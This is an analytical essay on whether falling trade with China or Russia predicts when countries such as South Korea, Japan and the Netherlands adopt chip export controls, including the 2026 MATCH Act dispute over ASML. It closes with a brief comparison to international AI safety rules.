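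Korea has been much firmer with Russia than with China. Since 2022 the number of otherwise uncontrolled products that need a licence for export to Russia has risen from 57 to 1,402. A revised Korean form for exporters of such products lists Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus as destinations, but not China. Russia is a far smaller market for Korea than China, which fits the idea that governments restrict trade where they have little to lose. But Russia was also fighting a war, and most of Korea's partners were already restricting sales to it.

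### Did the trade shift come first?

The Bank of Korea compares 2023 with the year to June 2026, which ended about two weeks before the ministry published its proposal. China's share of AI-related exports had therefore fallen before Seoul took its biggest step on chips, as the exposure claim predicts. It is less clear whether the share fell before the earlier steps. Controls on the 21 items were due to take effect in the first half of 2025, and the bank's two periods don't show whether the fall came before, during or after those months.

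AI spending raised the American and Taiwanese shares. Market forces also reduced China's share, but Washington may have caused some of that fall, since its December 2024 rule restricted sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory to China.

The products do not match either. Korea's exports moved towards the United States mainly because of memory, while Seoul's new entries cover processors and tools. A shift in memory sales would lower the cost of controls on memory, but it would lower the cost of controls on deposition tools only if the government considers the chip industry as a whole. The April dialogue shows that it consults chip firms together. As in the first section, the level at which exposure is measured matters, because the Korean evidence is irrelevant to the claim unless exposure is measured across the whole industry.

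### Korea against the four predictions

If shrinking trade predicts when a state joins, sales of the controlled product should fall beforehand. Sales of the Korean tools plausibly did fall, because American extraterritorial controls had covered them for a year and a half before the July 2026 notice. But Washington would then have caused the fall that is supposed to explain the decision, as with the Dutch extension in 2024. The sums that firms spent on redesigns also show that some of the trade continued.

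Korea is the best modern evidence that states highly exposed to the target stay out of export controls. It issued no matching rule in 2023, when China took a third of its AI-related exports and Korea's two largest chip firms ran big plants there. It acted only after that share had fallen. Washington may also have needed Korea less than Japan and the Netherlands at first, since those two countries make the tools that China found hardest to replace. But the plants, arguably Korea's largest exposure, were all still in China when Seoul expanded its control list.

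Shrinking trade with China poorly predicts when the three countries joined. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023 and then sold far more to China, whereas South Korea acted last and did the least, even though China's share of its trade fell. Most of that decline came after the other two had joined, so it could not have made Korea act early, but the order in which the three countries acted still does not support the claim.

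The fourth prediction, that states resist controls on goods they still sell in volume, initially seems to fit Korea best, but US controls weaken the match. Memory is a major Korean export to China, and BKL's list of changes does not include high-bandwidth memory. US law has restricted sales of that memory to China since December 2024, however, so Korean makers would have lost few further sales under a Korean rule. Adopting one might also have earned Korea an exemption that returned licensing decisions to Seoul, as the Netherlands did for The Hague. By the reasoning behind the exposure claim, Korea should have adopted such a rule.

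South Korea most likely did not adopt its own controls on memory chips because it feared retaliation. Beijing can blame Washington as long as American law blocks the sales, but a Korean law would make Seoul responsible, and China could retaliate against Korean plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian or restrict supplies of germanium and gallium. If this explanation is right, Korea should remain reluctant to control memory exports even if its sales to China disappear, and become more willing if Samsung or SK Hynix sells its Chinese factories.

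## What the statistical studies find

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are only three cases, and two of them joined through the same talks. Statistical studies cover more countries and many more observations, but none measures the outcome in the exposure claim, a government's decision to adopt a matching control. Some measured whether states turned away a Chinese supplier, or how much controlled technology they sold to China. Others measured what happened to trade after controls began. This second group also bears on the claim, though less obviously, because controls change the exposure that is supposed to explain them.

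### Huawei, American troops and trade

The Huawei study mentioned earlier has the broadest sample, 70 of the world's larger economies. Christie and colleagues used news reports to place each country on a four-step scale as of 15 October 2021. Eighteen used Huawei's equipment in their 5G networks without restriction (step 1), 23 were open to it (step 2), 23 had put up serious obstacles (step 3) and six had banned it (step 4). Japan was at step 4, the Netherlands and Germany at step 3, and South Korea at step 2.

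The study used ordered logit regression, which suits ranked outcomes with no measured distance between the ranks. A positive coefficient means that countries with a higher value of that variable tended to be closer to a ban. The trade figures are percentages of a country's total imports, exports or trade.

| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error | States in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy (logarithm) | 0.503 | 0.219 | 70 |
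| Alliance or partnership with the US | 1.048 | 0.608 | 68 |
| American troops in the country (logarithm) | 0.283 | 0.107 | 68 |
| Share of arms imports from the US | 0.018 | 0.008 | 68 |
| Imports from China | −0.082 | 0.012 | 52 |
| Exports to China | 0.005 | 0.019 | 52 |
| Total trade with China | −0.038 | 0.039 | 52 |

The results for American protection are the most consistent. In one model, with the other measures at their averages, a state with the fewest American troops had a predicted 44 per cent chance of using Huawei freely and a 2 per cent chance of banning it. A state with the most troops had a 5 per cent chance of using it freely and a 25 per cent chance of banning it.

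Exports to China are the closest measure of what the exposure claim means by commercial exposure, and their coefficient is almost zero. Taken at face value, a country that sends ten percentage points more of its exports to China has 1.05 times the odds of taking a tougher stance. The margin of error runs from about 0.73 to 1.52, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

Imports from China seem to matter more. A ten-point increase cuts the odds of a tougher stance by 56 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of trade as a small factor. But the printed numbers look unreliable. A coefficient of 0.082 with a standard error of 0.012 would be by far the strongest result in the study, yet the text describes the result for American troops as the strongest. The table also lists five thresholds between steps, but a four-step scale has only three, so the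 table probably shows a six-step version that the researchers ran as a check.

The trade model includes imports, exports and total trade together. Total trade is nearly a combination of the other two, and this overlap makes each coefficient less certain. No model includes both American troops and trade with China, so the study does not test the two explanations directly against each other. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that improves as it approaches zero, works out at −1.64 per state for the model of American protection and −1.58 for the trade model. The trade model fits better by this measure, but it has more variables and fewer states, so this does not make trade the better explanation. The case for security ties rests on the consistency of the three measures, not on a better overall fit.

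The bigger limitation for the exposure claim is that the study compares trade levels, mostly from 2019, with each country's stance at a single date. It can show whether countries that trade a lot with China treat Huawei more gently, but not whether countries became tougher after their trade shrank.

### Sales of controlled goods

Pryor studied the goods that export controls actually cover, but only for exports from the United States, Britain and Japan. Pryor followed eight customs codes from 1998 to 2015, grouped into encryption equipment, navigation instruments, thermal imaging, chemicals that can go into weapons, and telescopic rifle sights. Over that period the three countries' combined exports of these goods to China grew from $219 million to $1,757 million, not adjusted for inflation.

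Pryor then plotted these exports against two measures of economic interest: the country's total exports as a share of its economy, and the share of the economy that came from the industry making the goods. If commercial interest drove licensing, both should have risen with sales to China. The plot for total exports was almost flat for Britain and the United States and sloped upwards for Japan. The plot for the industry's share showed no pattern. Pryor concluded that the data gave no strong support to either idea.

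This is weak evidence against the exposure claim. The first measure covers exports to the whole world, because Pryor judged that dependence on China would overlap too much with the outcome, but a country can export a great deal and sell little to China. Sales depend on Chinese demand as well as licensing, so a rise may reflect more approved applications or more orders. Most important, all three countries had already adopted the same Wassenaar lists, so any differences among them concern how freely each government granted licences, not whether it had joined.

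The data are also incomplete, with about 17 per cent of values missing. Britain published no figures for some chemicals or for rifle sights. Some customs codes cover mostly uncontrolled goods, and goods under the thermal-imaging code for Britain and Japan had a less than 5 per cent likelihood of being controlled.

Pryor found that the United States and Japan sold less to China in the groups of goods with the most direct military uses, while Britain sold more. This fits the idea that governments that see China as a military threat control exports more strictly. But the finding rests on two groups of goods, and on only one of them for Britain.

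### Germany and the wrong industry

Exposure can look small when a researcher measures the wrong industry. *A Chip War Made in Germany* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) examines why German chip suppliers were working around American controls, although they were no more involved in China than Japanese and Korean firms, which had often signalled that they would comply or had even withdrawn.

The table gives their figures for 2022 exports of chipmaking equipment and materials to China. The last column adds whether each country had controls on chipmaking tools matching the American ones by the end of 2023.

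| Country | Exports to China ($ million) | China's share of the country's exports of these goods | Matching controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8,928 | 28.7% | Yes |
| Netherlands | 2,450 | 14.7% | Yes |
| Taiwan | 2,192 | 34.4% | No |
| South Korea | 1,601 | 51.3% | No |
| Germany | 926 | 25.8% | No |

Low exposure to China, measured by share, corresponds fairly well with joining. The Netherlands had the lowest share and joined, while Taiwan and South Korea had the highest and stayed out. Germany is the exception, since it stayed out with a lower share than Japan, which joined. Measured by value, the pattern reverses. The two countries that sold the most to China were the two that joined, probably because Washington needed their machines more.

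Five countries are too few to show whether exposure predicts joining. Two of the five joined, and there are ten possible pairs, so even a perfect match between exposure and joining would occur by chance one time in ten.

To explain the German puzzle, Germann and colleagues examined three firms:

- Merck, which makes gases and chemicals for chip factories, earned 13 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China and held 64 per cent of its long-term assets in the United States. It was still building a new plant in China and replacing American components with others.
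- Siemens, one of four firms that dominate chip-design software, earned 12 per cent of its revenue in China. In 2022 the press reported that two of its Chinese distributors had resold other Siemens software to universities with military ties. Siemens kept the distributors until Washington put them on the Entity List in June 2023.
- SÜSS MicroTec, a small toolmaker that reportedly made a third of its sales in China, was expanding in Taiwan and looking for substitutes for its American suppliers.

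They attribute this to what they call secondary exposure. All three firms sell to Infineon, the leading maker of chips for cars, which earned 32 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China and 51 per cent of its revenue from the car industry. Germany's carmakers depend heavily on the Chinese market, and Chinese law lets Beijing seize the assets of companies that support discriminatory restrictions. If one of the three firms joined the American effort, Beijing could therefore retaliate against the carmakers that Infineon supplies.

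The map of suppliers and customers shows that these links exist, but not that managers at Merck or SÜSS MicroTec had carmakers in mind. A firm with an eighth or a third of its sales in China has its own reason to protect those sales. All three firms behaved alike, so the study has no compliant German firm for comparison. Japan is also a problem for the argument, because its carmakers worried about Chinese retaliation too, as Toyota's private warning showed, and Japan still joined.

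The study examines firms, not the governments that the exposure claim is about. If the German government also puts cars first, as Hirschman's reasoning suggests, a researcher who tracked only chipmaking equipment would mistake a fall in German toolmakers' sales for a sign that Germany was about to join the controls.

The German case also shows that a government's decision can be hard to date. In 2023 German officials began screening exports of chipmaking equipment more strictly, and SÜSS MicroTec complained of delayed deliveries, although the legal basis had not fundamentally changed. Japan put electron-beam lithography machines on its control list that year, while the German firm Raith went on selling them to China. A list of new regulations would not include Germany's stricter screening of some tools or its choice to leave others alone.

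### Who joined the sanctions on Russia

The sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine offer a larger sample. Dozens of governments had to decide within weeks whether to join, and their trade with Russia varied widely. If trade exposure explains their decisions, governments whose exports to Russia had fallen since the first sanctions in 2014 should have been more willing to join.

Much of the statistical work on this episode explains outcomes other than joining export controls. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, analysed votes on Ukraine in the UN General Assembly in March and April 2022. It concludes that Russian arms sales, foreign aid and propaganda affected states' positions. But a government could vote to condemn Russia and go on trading with it, because the vote itself cost the country's firms no sales.

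Research published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, found that countries that imposed sanctions cut their exports of sanctioned products to Russia by 80 per cent, while other countries raised theirs by 40 per cent. How much of the lost trade this replaced depends on how much each group sold to Russia before. If each had sold $100 million of the goods, the other countries' extra $40 million would have replaced half of the $80 million lost. If the sanctioning countries had sold $300 million and the others $100 million, it would have replaced only a sixth of the $240 million lost.

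The same research found that the sanctioning countries' exports of unsanctioned products to Russia also fell by 40 per cent. Firms may have left because of payment problems, public pressure or fear of further rules. Whatever the reason, a researcher who measured exposure in 2023 would find that coalition countries traded very little with Russia, and could easily mistake a result of joining for its cause.

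### How American chip controls changed other countries' sales

The closest estimate of backfilling in chips comes from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre. It tracks monthly exports under 32 product codes from January 2017 to August 2024, a period that includes four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. The exporters are the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

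The method, a triple difference, compares exports before and after a round of controls, exports to China with exports to other places, and products that the United States restricted with chip-related products that it did not. Suppose a country's sales of a restricted type of tool to China rise from 100 to 150, while its sales of that tool elsewhere and of other products everywhere stay the same. The estimated effect is 50 per cent. If sales of the tool had risen by half in every market, the estimate would be zero, because the method does not attribute a worldwide increase to the controls.

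Bonnet and colleagues' preferred estimate is that American exports of restricted types of chip to China fell by about 22 per cent. Third countries' exports of restricted types of chipmaking equipment rose by 66 per cent, or roughly $11 billion above the annual average before the controls. The EU's rose by 139 per cent, Singapore's by 94 and Japan's by 65, while Taiwan's fell by 38 per cent. They calculate that, if a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 5 per cent, the American controls raised foreign toolmakers' exports overall by as much as an export subsidy of about 13 per cent would have.

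Much of this was not strictly backfilling, because the study found no significant fall in American equipment exports to China. Chinese firms were buying more from nearly everyone, and non-American suppliers received most of the extra orders. American firms might have won more of those orders without the controls, but the estimates don't show how many.

The 66 per cent figure is probably also too high an estimate of the controls' effect, because China was subsidising its chip industry throughout, and the subsidies may have raised demand for the tools that Washington restricted. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, the coefficient fell from 0.508 to 0.313, which lowers the estimated rise from 66 to 37 per cent. The effect was still clearly different from zero.

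Comparing sales to China with sales to other markets can also inflate the estimate. In the year to March 2024, Tokyo Electron's sales rose 54 per cent in China and fell 40 per cent elsewhere, so its Chinese sales appear to have risen about 155 per cent relative to other markets. Much of the EU's increase came from ASML, which was filling Chinese orders placed before October 2022. Some of Singapore's gain may belong to American toolmakers, which also build machines there.

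Customs data also do not separate restricted machines from older ones under the same code. A Chinese factory's purchase of an unrestricted Japanese tool therefore counts the same as a purchase of the advanced model it could no longer get from America. Sales of unrestricted tools undermine the controls much less, but they add just as much to Japan's exposure.

### The lead state can raise its partners' exposure

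The first two rounds of controls covered only chips and had no clear effect on third countries' sales. Bonnet and colleagues link the October 2022 round to a 28 per cent rise in third countries' equipment exports and the November 2023 round to a 74 per cent rise. Across the rounds, the effect was small at first and grew much larger after about eight months.

The Dutch and Japanese governments reached their understanding with Washington in January 2023, before most of the increase in exposure, and their rules took effect in July and September, while exposure was still rising. A researcher studying this decision will therefore see fairly stable exposure beforehand if they date it by the understanding, but sharply rising exposure if they use the dates the rules took effect.

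By going first, the United States gave its partners more sales to lose by following. If the exposure claim is right, this should have made them less willing to join, and even less willing the longer Washington waited. Martin's account of sanctions predicts instead that going first helps. The Dutch and Japanese agreed within four months, which fits Martin's account better, but that left little time for the new sales to affect their decision.

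American controls can also reduce a country's trade with China before that country adopts controls of its own. A 2024 study by Ando and others, which Bonnet and colleagues cite, found that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. Taiwan's equipment exports also fell, although it had no formal deal with Washington. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to the close ties between the Taiwanese and American chip industries. If Taiwan then adopted a matching rule, its case would be flawed as evidence in the same way as the Dutch extension of 2024, because Washington had helped cause the fall in trade.

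### Trade among members

Joining an export control regime can lower a country's exposure to the target even if its sales there stay the same, because it may sell more to the other members. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, estimated the effect of membership on trade between members. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, the distance between them and similar factors, to test whether pairs in the same regime trade more than predicted. From 1965 to 2010, pairs of countries that both belonged to an export control regime, such as CoCom or Wassenaar, traded considerably more with each other than non-members did. The effect differed between regimes and was comparable in size to that of a preferential trade agreement.

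One likely reason is that members trust each other's controls and so require fewer licences, as the United States did when it exempted countries with equivalent quantum rules. This matters for the exposure claim because growth in trade with members lowers the target's share of a country's exports even when sales to the target stay the same. For example, if a country sells 20 to the target and 80 to fellow members, and joining raises its sales to members by 30 per cent (an illustrative figure), those sales become 104 and the target's share falls from 20 to about 16 per cent.

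The extra trade may also have come from other changes at the same time. The *Supplemental Appendix* to Fan, Handley and Limão's paper lists when each country joined the various regimes and NATO. Poland and the Czech Republic, for example, joined Wassenaar in 1996, a missile technology regime in 1998 and NATO in 1999, while they were turning their whole economies towards the West. Trade among such countries would have grown without any export control regime, and an average over 45 years does not show whether trade growth or membership came first in a particular country.

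### A study that would test the claim

A direct test would follow countries and products over time, month by month, including those that never joined. For each product that the lead state wanted its partners to restrict, the record would start with the American request, or with Washington's own control if the request was secret. It would end when the country adopted a matching rule or when the data ran out. A simple version would be

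log odds of joining this month = a + b × earlier fall in sales + c × level of sales + d × other causes

for countries that have not yet joined. The exposure claim predicts that b is positive, so that countries whose sales have fallen further are more likely to join. The logic behind the claim, that joining costs little, predicts that c is negative. Separating b from c would show whether a fall matters in itself or only because it leaves little to lose.

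A test should measure the fall in sales before a country is asked to join. Later sales reflect stockpiling, backfilling and quiet licence refusals, so a researcher should leave them out or analyse them separately. The test would also need to account for other causes, including reliance on American protection, the American content of the country's machines, the strength of demand from other buyers, and any known offer or threat. Even an early fall in sales may have political causes, so the best evidence would come from falls that began for other reasons, such as a slump in China's demand for phones or the arrival of a good Chinese competitor. If governments joined more often after those falls than after years of steady trade, that would be real support for the claim that shrinking trade predicts joining.

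Much of the trade data exists, since Bonnet and colleagues have monthly figures for the main exporters. They took the dates of American measures from the Global Trade Alert, a database that also covers other governments' measures. The customs codes are too broad to support a claim about particular machines, and the German and Dutch records leave the dates of those partner governments' decisions uncertain by months.

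Membership of a regime is a poor substitute for those dates. According to the appendix by Fan and colleagues, 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members joined in the same year, 1996, so researchers could learn something from the timing of only nine decisions. CoCom's early dates are also uncertain. The appendix lists Portugal as joining in 1951 and Japan in 1952, each a year earlier than in the section on CoCom. Fan and colleagues warn that such differences could matter to anyone who uses the early years.

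No statistical study appears to have tested whether shrinking trade with the target predicts when countries join technology export controls. A master's thesis by Heim (2003), *Explaining Regime Formation*, used regression to test whether liberal identity explains participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control regime. The theory did well for developed states and failed for developing ones, but the thesis did not test whether falling trade with a target predicted participation.

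The main obstacle to statistical study may be how few independent decisions there are. Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment in 2023, but that was one choice by one government, so counting it as 23 observations would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. With so few supplier countries, no statistical technique can produce much certainty. Studying the sanctions on Russia would add many more governments, although the shock of the invasion may have outweighed the influence of trade. If CoCom's members opened the records of its list reviews, researchers could study many more products, since the same governments decided item by item over four decades.

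## The 2026 MATCH Act dispute

The Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments made their earlier decisions after private talks, with American threats mostly in the background. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would write the threat into law and set a deadline. Its sponsors introduced the bill in a year when ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall sharply, so the dispute tests whether a falling share makes the Dutch government more willing to restrict the remaining sales. The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026.

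### The bill and its progress in Congress

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. Its sponsors include the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that, under the original text, governments whose firms make such tools, the Dutch and Japanese among them, would have 150 days to bring their rules on Chinese chipmakers into line with the American ones. ASML could then neither deliver new machines to China nor supply maintenance, software updates and spare parts for the 300 or more DUV machines probably running there.

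Accounts differ on what would happen to a country that missed the deadline. IO+ writes that the Commerce Department could extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines containing American technology. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the Senate sponsors say it would have to do so. The difference matters to allies because a mandatory rule would leave less room for the leniency that Washington showed under the Battle Act of 1951.

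In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in late autumn, after a scandal over the suspected smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved the three measures in early December, just before leading a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

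On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a White House security official under President Biden, told Reuters that the new version was softer than the original. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that firms may now sell to China. The same day, the Dutch press was still carrying comments by Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, that the measure was too broad and might slip into 2027.

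Neither chamber had voted on the final text by 9 December, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill.

### What the Dutch government did

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. He said afterwards that export control "works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The Dutch government hoped this would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

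Criticism grew sharper in November, when the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch parliament asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (ANP, 2026, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*), and the cabinet sent its own letter in early December.

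Sjoerdsma was also working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the cabinet would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. These details are from Reuters, as reported by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in emphasizing disputes between allies. But Dutch sources show the same determination. In *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, Darroch (2026) quotes him as saying that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect". Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf for two more days of talks in Washington.

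A request not to enforce the law is milder than what European governments did in the 1982 pipeline dispute, when they told their firms to ignore the American embargo. Such a request also depends on discretion that the Senate sponsors say the bill would remove.

### ASML's Chinese sales in 2026

ASML still expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Press reports that give 33 per cent for 2025 use China's share of machine sales, which makes the drop look bigger.

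ASML's sales to China have probably fallen much less in euros. The company's worldwide sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If China accounted for 20 per cent of that, it bought about €2.3 billion, against an average of €2.4 billion a quarter in 2025. The 20 per cent is a forecast for the whole year, so the quarter's actual figure may differ. ASML's January forecast assumed average worldwide sales of at most €9.75 billion a quarter, and third-quarter sales were a fifth higher. Sales to China for the year may therefore exceed the €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion implied by that forecast.

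Measured as a share, Dutch exposure has fallen by about a third since 2025, which should make the government more willing to restrict sales, but it has become less willing. Measured in euros, exposure has hardly changed, so the resistance is no surprise. A refusal to join cannot refute the strict version of the exposure claim, whichever measure is used. The weak version is consistent with the Dutch resistance only if exposure is measured in euros.

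### The size of the request

The MATCH Act would cost ASML much more than the 2023 rule, which the company expected to have no material effect. All the estimates predate the softer December text, so they may be too high for the version that Congress will vote on.

| Who made the estimate | What ASML would lose |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 10% of revenue and about 12% of earnings per share |
| Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief | 14–15% of revenue and 16–17% of operating income |
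| Figure usually cited for servicing alone | $1–1.5 billion |
| Upper limit cited by critics of the bill | $9 billion, close to a year's sales in China |

The bank's figures come from Pascoe (2026), *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) presents Dassen's estimate of a 14 or 15 per cent loss of revenue as the effect of a full ban on servicing. But ASML earned only about €1.4 billion, roughly 4 per cent of its revenue, from servicing and upgrades in China in 2025, by the estimate in the section on the Netherlands. Dassen's figure would mean a loss of nearly €5 billion, half of ASML's sales in China. It makes sense only if it includes new machines that Chinese customers would stop buying once ASML could no longer maintain them. Dassen also has a reason to choose a pessimistic assumption, so JPMorgan's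 estimate is the safer guide.

By both estimates, however, the cost of joining can rise several times over while China's share of ASML's sales falls by a third, because the MATCH Act would cover much more than the 2023 rule did. China's share of sales alone therefore cannot predict when a government will join.

### Servicing income

Full order books would help ASML replace lost sales of new machines in China much more than lost servicing revenue there. It cannot sell another customer the servicing of a machine installed in China, though it could move some engineers and spare parts elsewhere. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of total sales.

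Stockpiling makes this income more important. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so they will soon need fewer new ones whatever Congress does. But the machines they have bought still need maintenance. IO+ estimates that factories would start losing output after 12 to 18 months without servicing, which explains why the bill's supporters want a servicing ban so much and why Beijing would resent it.

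If the exposure claim holds for individual products, the Dutch government should make concessions on new immersion machines before servicing, as it did up to 2025.

### Compulsion

Dutch ministers say they object to Washington's method. Sjoerdsma's remark about conviction, the Dutch entry into Pax Silica and parliament's use of the words "in this form" suggest that the government would discuss further limits if Washington withdrew the ultimatum. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, likewise said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

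But in June Sjoerdsma also said that the matter concerned "the core of our economy and our earning capacity". A government that only wanted to protect ASML's sales would talk about sovereignty too, because it sounds better abroad. If the Dutch government declines a voluntary version of the same limits, with no threat attached, compulsion was not the main problem.

Sjoerdsma also complains that Washington still lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while demanding more from its allies. Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may address this complaint, since it would stop American firms from selling chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. If Martin is right that a leader's own losses make its requests more persuasive, Dutch resistance should soften once the whole package becomes law, even if ASML's Chinese sales do not change.

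### Nexperia and the fear of retaliation

The Netherlands had recently been through a damaging dispute with China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. The chips are cheap and simple, but every car contains hundreds of them. Carmakers warned that their production lines might stop, and Honda cut output in North America. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, after China had begun to let shipments resume.

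The dispute was about control of a company, not exports to China, and the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act quoted above do not mention it, so it is only circumstantial evidence of why the Dutch government resists the bill. As one would expect from Hirschman's reasoning, carmakers bore most of the cost of the retaliation, even though the decision that prompted it concerned a chip firm.

China has also made it riskier to comply with American law. In 2026 it adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML's service contracts would be an obvious target. In April the Chinese commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" if the bill passed, and on 25 November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a declaration reaffirming the two countries' dialogue on export controls. Under the decision rule, expected retaliation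 has probably risen while China's share of sales was falling, and these changes push the decision in opposite directions.

The Dutch government might even miss the deadline on purpose for fear of Chinese retaliation. China would then have to blame the United States for the lost machines, as it can with Korean memory chips. But the Dutch would lose the power to decide on licences, which they took back from the Americans in 2024.

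### Japan

The public argument has centred on ASML, so there is less evidence so far about Japan. Japan faces the same deadline, and the bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon. Japanese toolmakers' sales to China have fallen in value as well as share, so the exposure claim predicts that Tokyo will accept wider controls sooner than The Hague.

Japan's relations with Beijing, already strained over Taiwan, complicate the comparison. In September 2026, Japan protested against Chinese measures that will limit Japanese exports of an important chipmaking chemical (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). Such penalties also change what Japan would lose by joining the controls, so if it joins first, falling sales will be only one possible reason.

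### What would count against the claim in 2027

If the president signs the bill at the end of December and the final text keeps the 150-day deadline, allies will have until about the end of May 2027. A matching rule adopted under that deadline would provide as little evidence about trade as the Dutch extension of 2024 did. A year in which the bill fails or Congress delays it would provide more useful evidence.

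| Event in 2027 | What it would mean for the exposure claim |
|---|---|
| The bill becomes law and the Netherlands or Japan adopts a matching rule before the deadline | Almost nothing |
| The bill fails, ASML's Chinese sales drop in euros, and The Hague limits more machines by its own choice | Support |
| The bill fails, those sales drop in euros, and The Hague refuses any new limits all year | Evidence against the weak version |
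| Without an American rule in force, either government restricts tools that still sell steadily in China | Another counterexample to the strict version |
| Japan's Chinese sales keep falling, but the Netherlands accepts wider controls first | Evidence against the prediction about timing |

ASML's annual results, due in January 2027, will show how much it sold to China in 2026, and so whether its exposure fell in money or only as a share of its sales. A voluntary Dutch ban on servicing while ASML's service revenue in China is still growing would be the strongest evidence against the claim that shrinking trade predicts joining export controls.

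## What this implies for coalitions around AI safety rules

The MATCH Act concerns machines that one state wants to keep from another. Governments are also discussing rules to stop AI systems from causing harm, whoever builds them. These rules, too, work better if many countries adopt them, because a developer in a country without rules can serve customers elsewhere. If countries join only once they have little to lose, the timing of such rules matters a great deal. But what a country gives up by joining depends on what the rule restricts.

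### Three kinds of rule

Like the controls examined so far, limits on supplying chips and chipmaking tools cost the firms that sell them money, and few countries would bear that cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas the goods on one international list of nuclear-related exports each have between 6 and 59 suppliers.

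Limits on training or releasing powerful models affect developers first. Few firms make the most capable ("frontier") models, so Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for building and running such models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Users around the world also lose something when a government blocks a model. A country without its own developers loses access to the service but has no developer profits to lose.

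Duties to test models, disclose risks and report incidents cost the least. Belfield expects compliance to take a small fraction of a developer's spending, because the few companies that can train frontier models do so only once or twice a year. Companies may mind what they have to reveal more than the cost of the tests. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne said that the American developer Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

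| Kind of rule | Main cost | Who pays most | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on supplying chips and tools | Lost sales | Chip and tool makers in a handful of countries | Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 |
| Limits on training or releasing models | Lost or delayed revenue, lost use | American and Chinese developers, and users everywhere | Surveillance software controls of 2013 |
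| Duties to test, disclose and report | Staff time, delay, lost secrecy | The same developers, but much less | Wassenaar's reporting rules |

Most existing AI safety rules are of the kind that costs least to adopt. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Britain tests models by agreement with developers, and the United States required developers to report large training runs from 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In June 2026, an American order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release.

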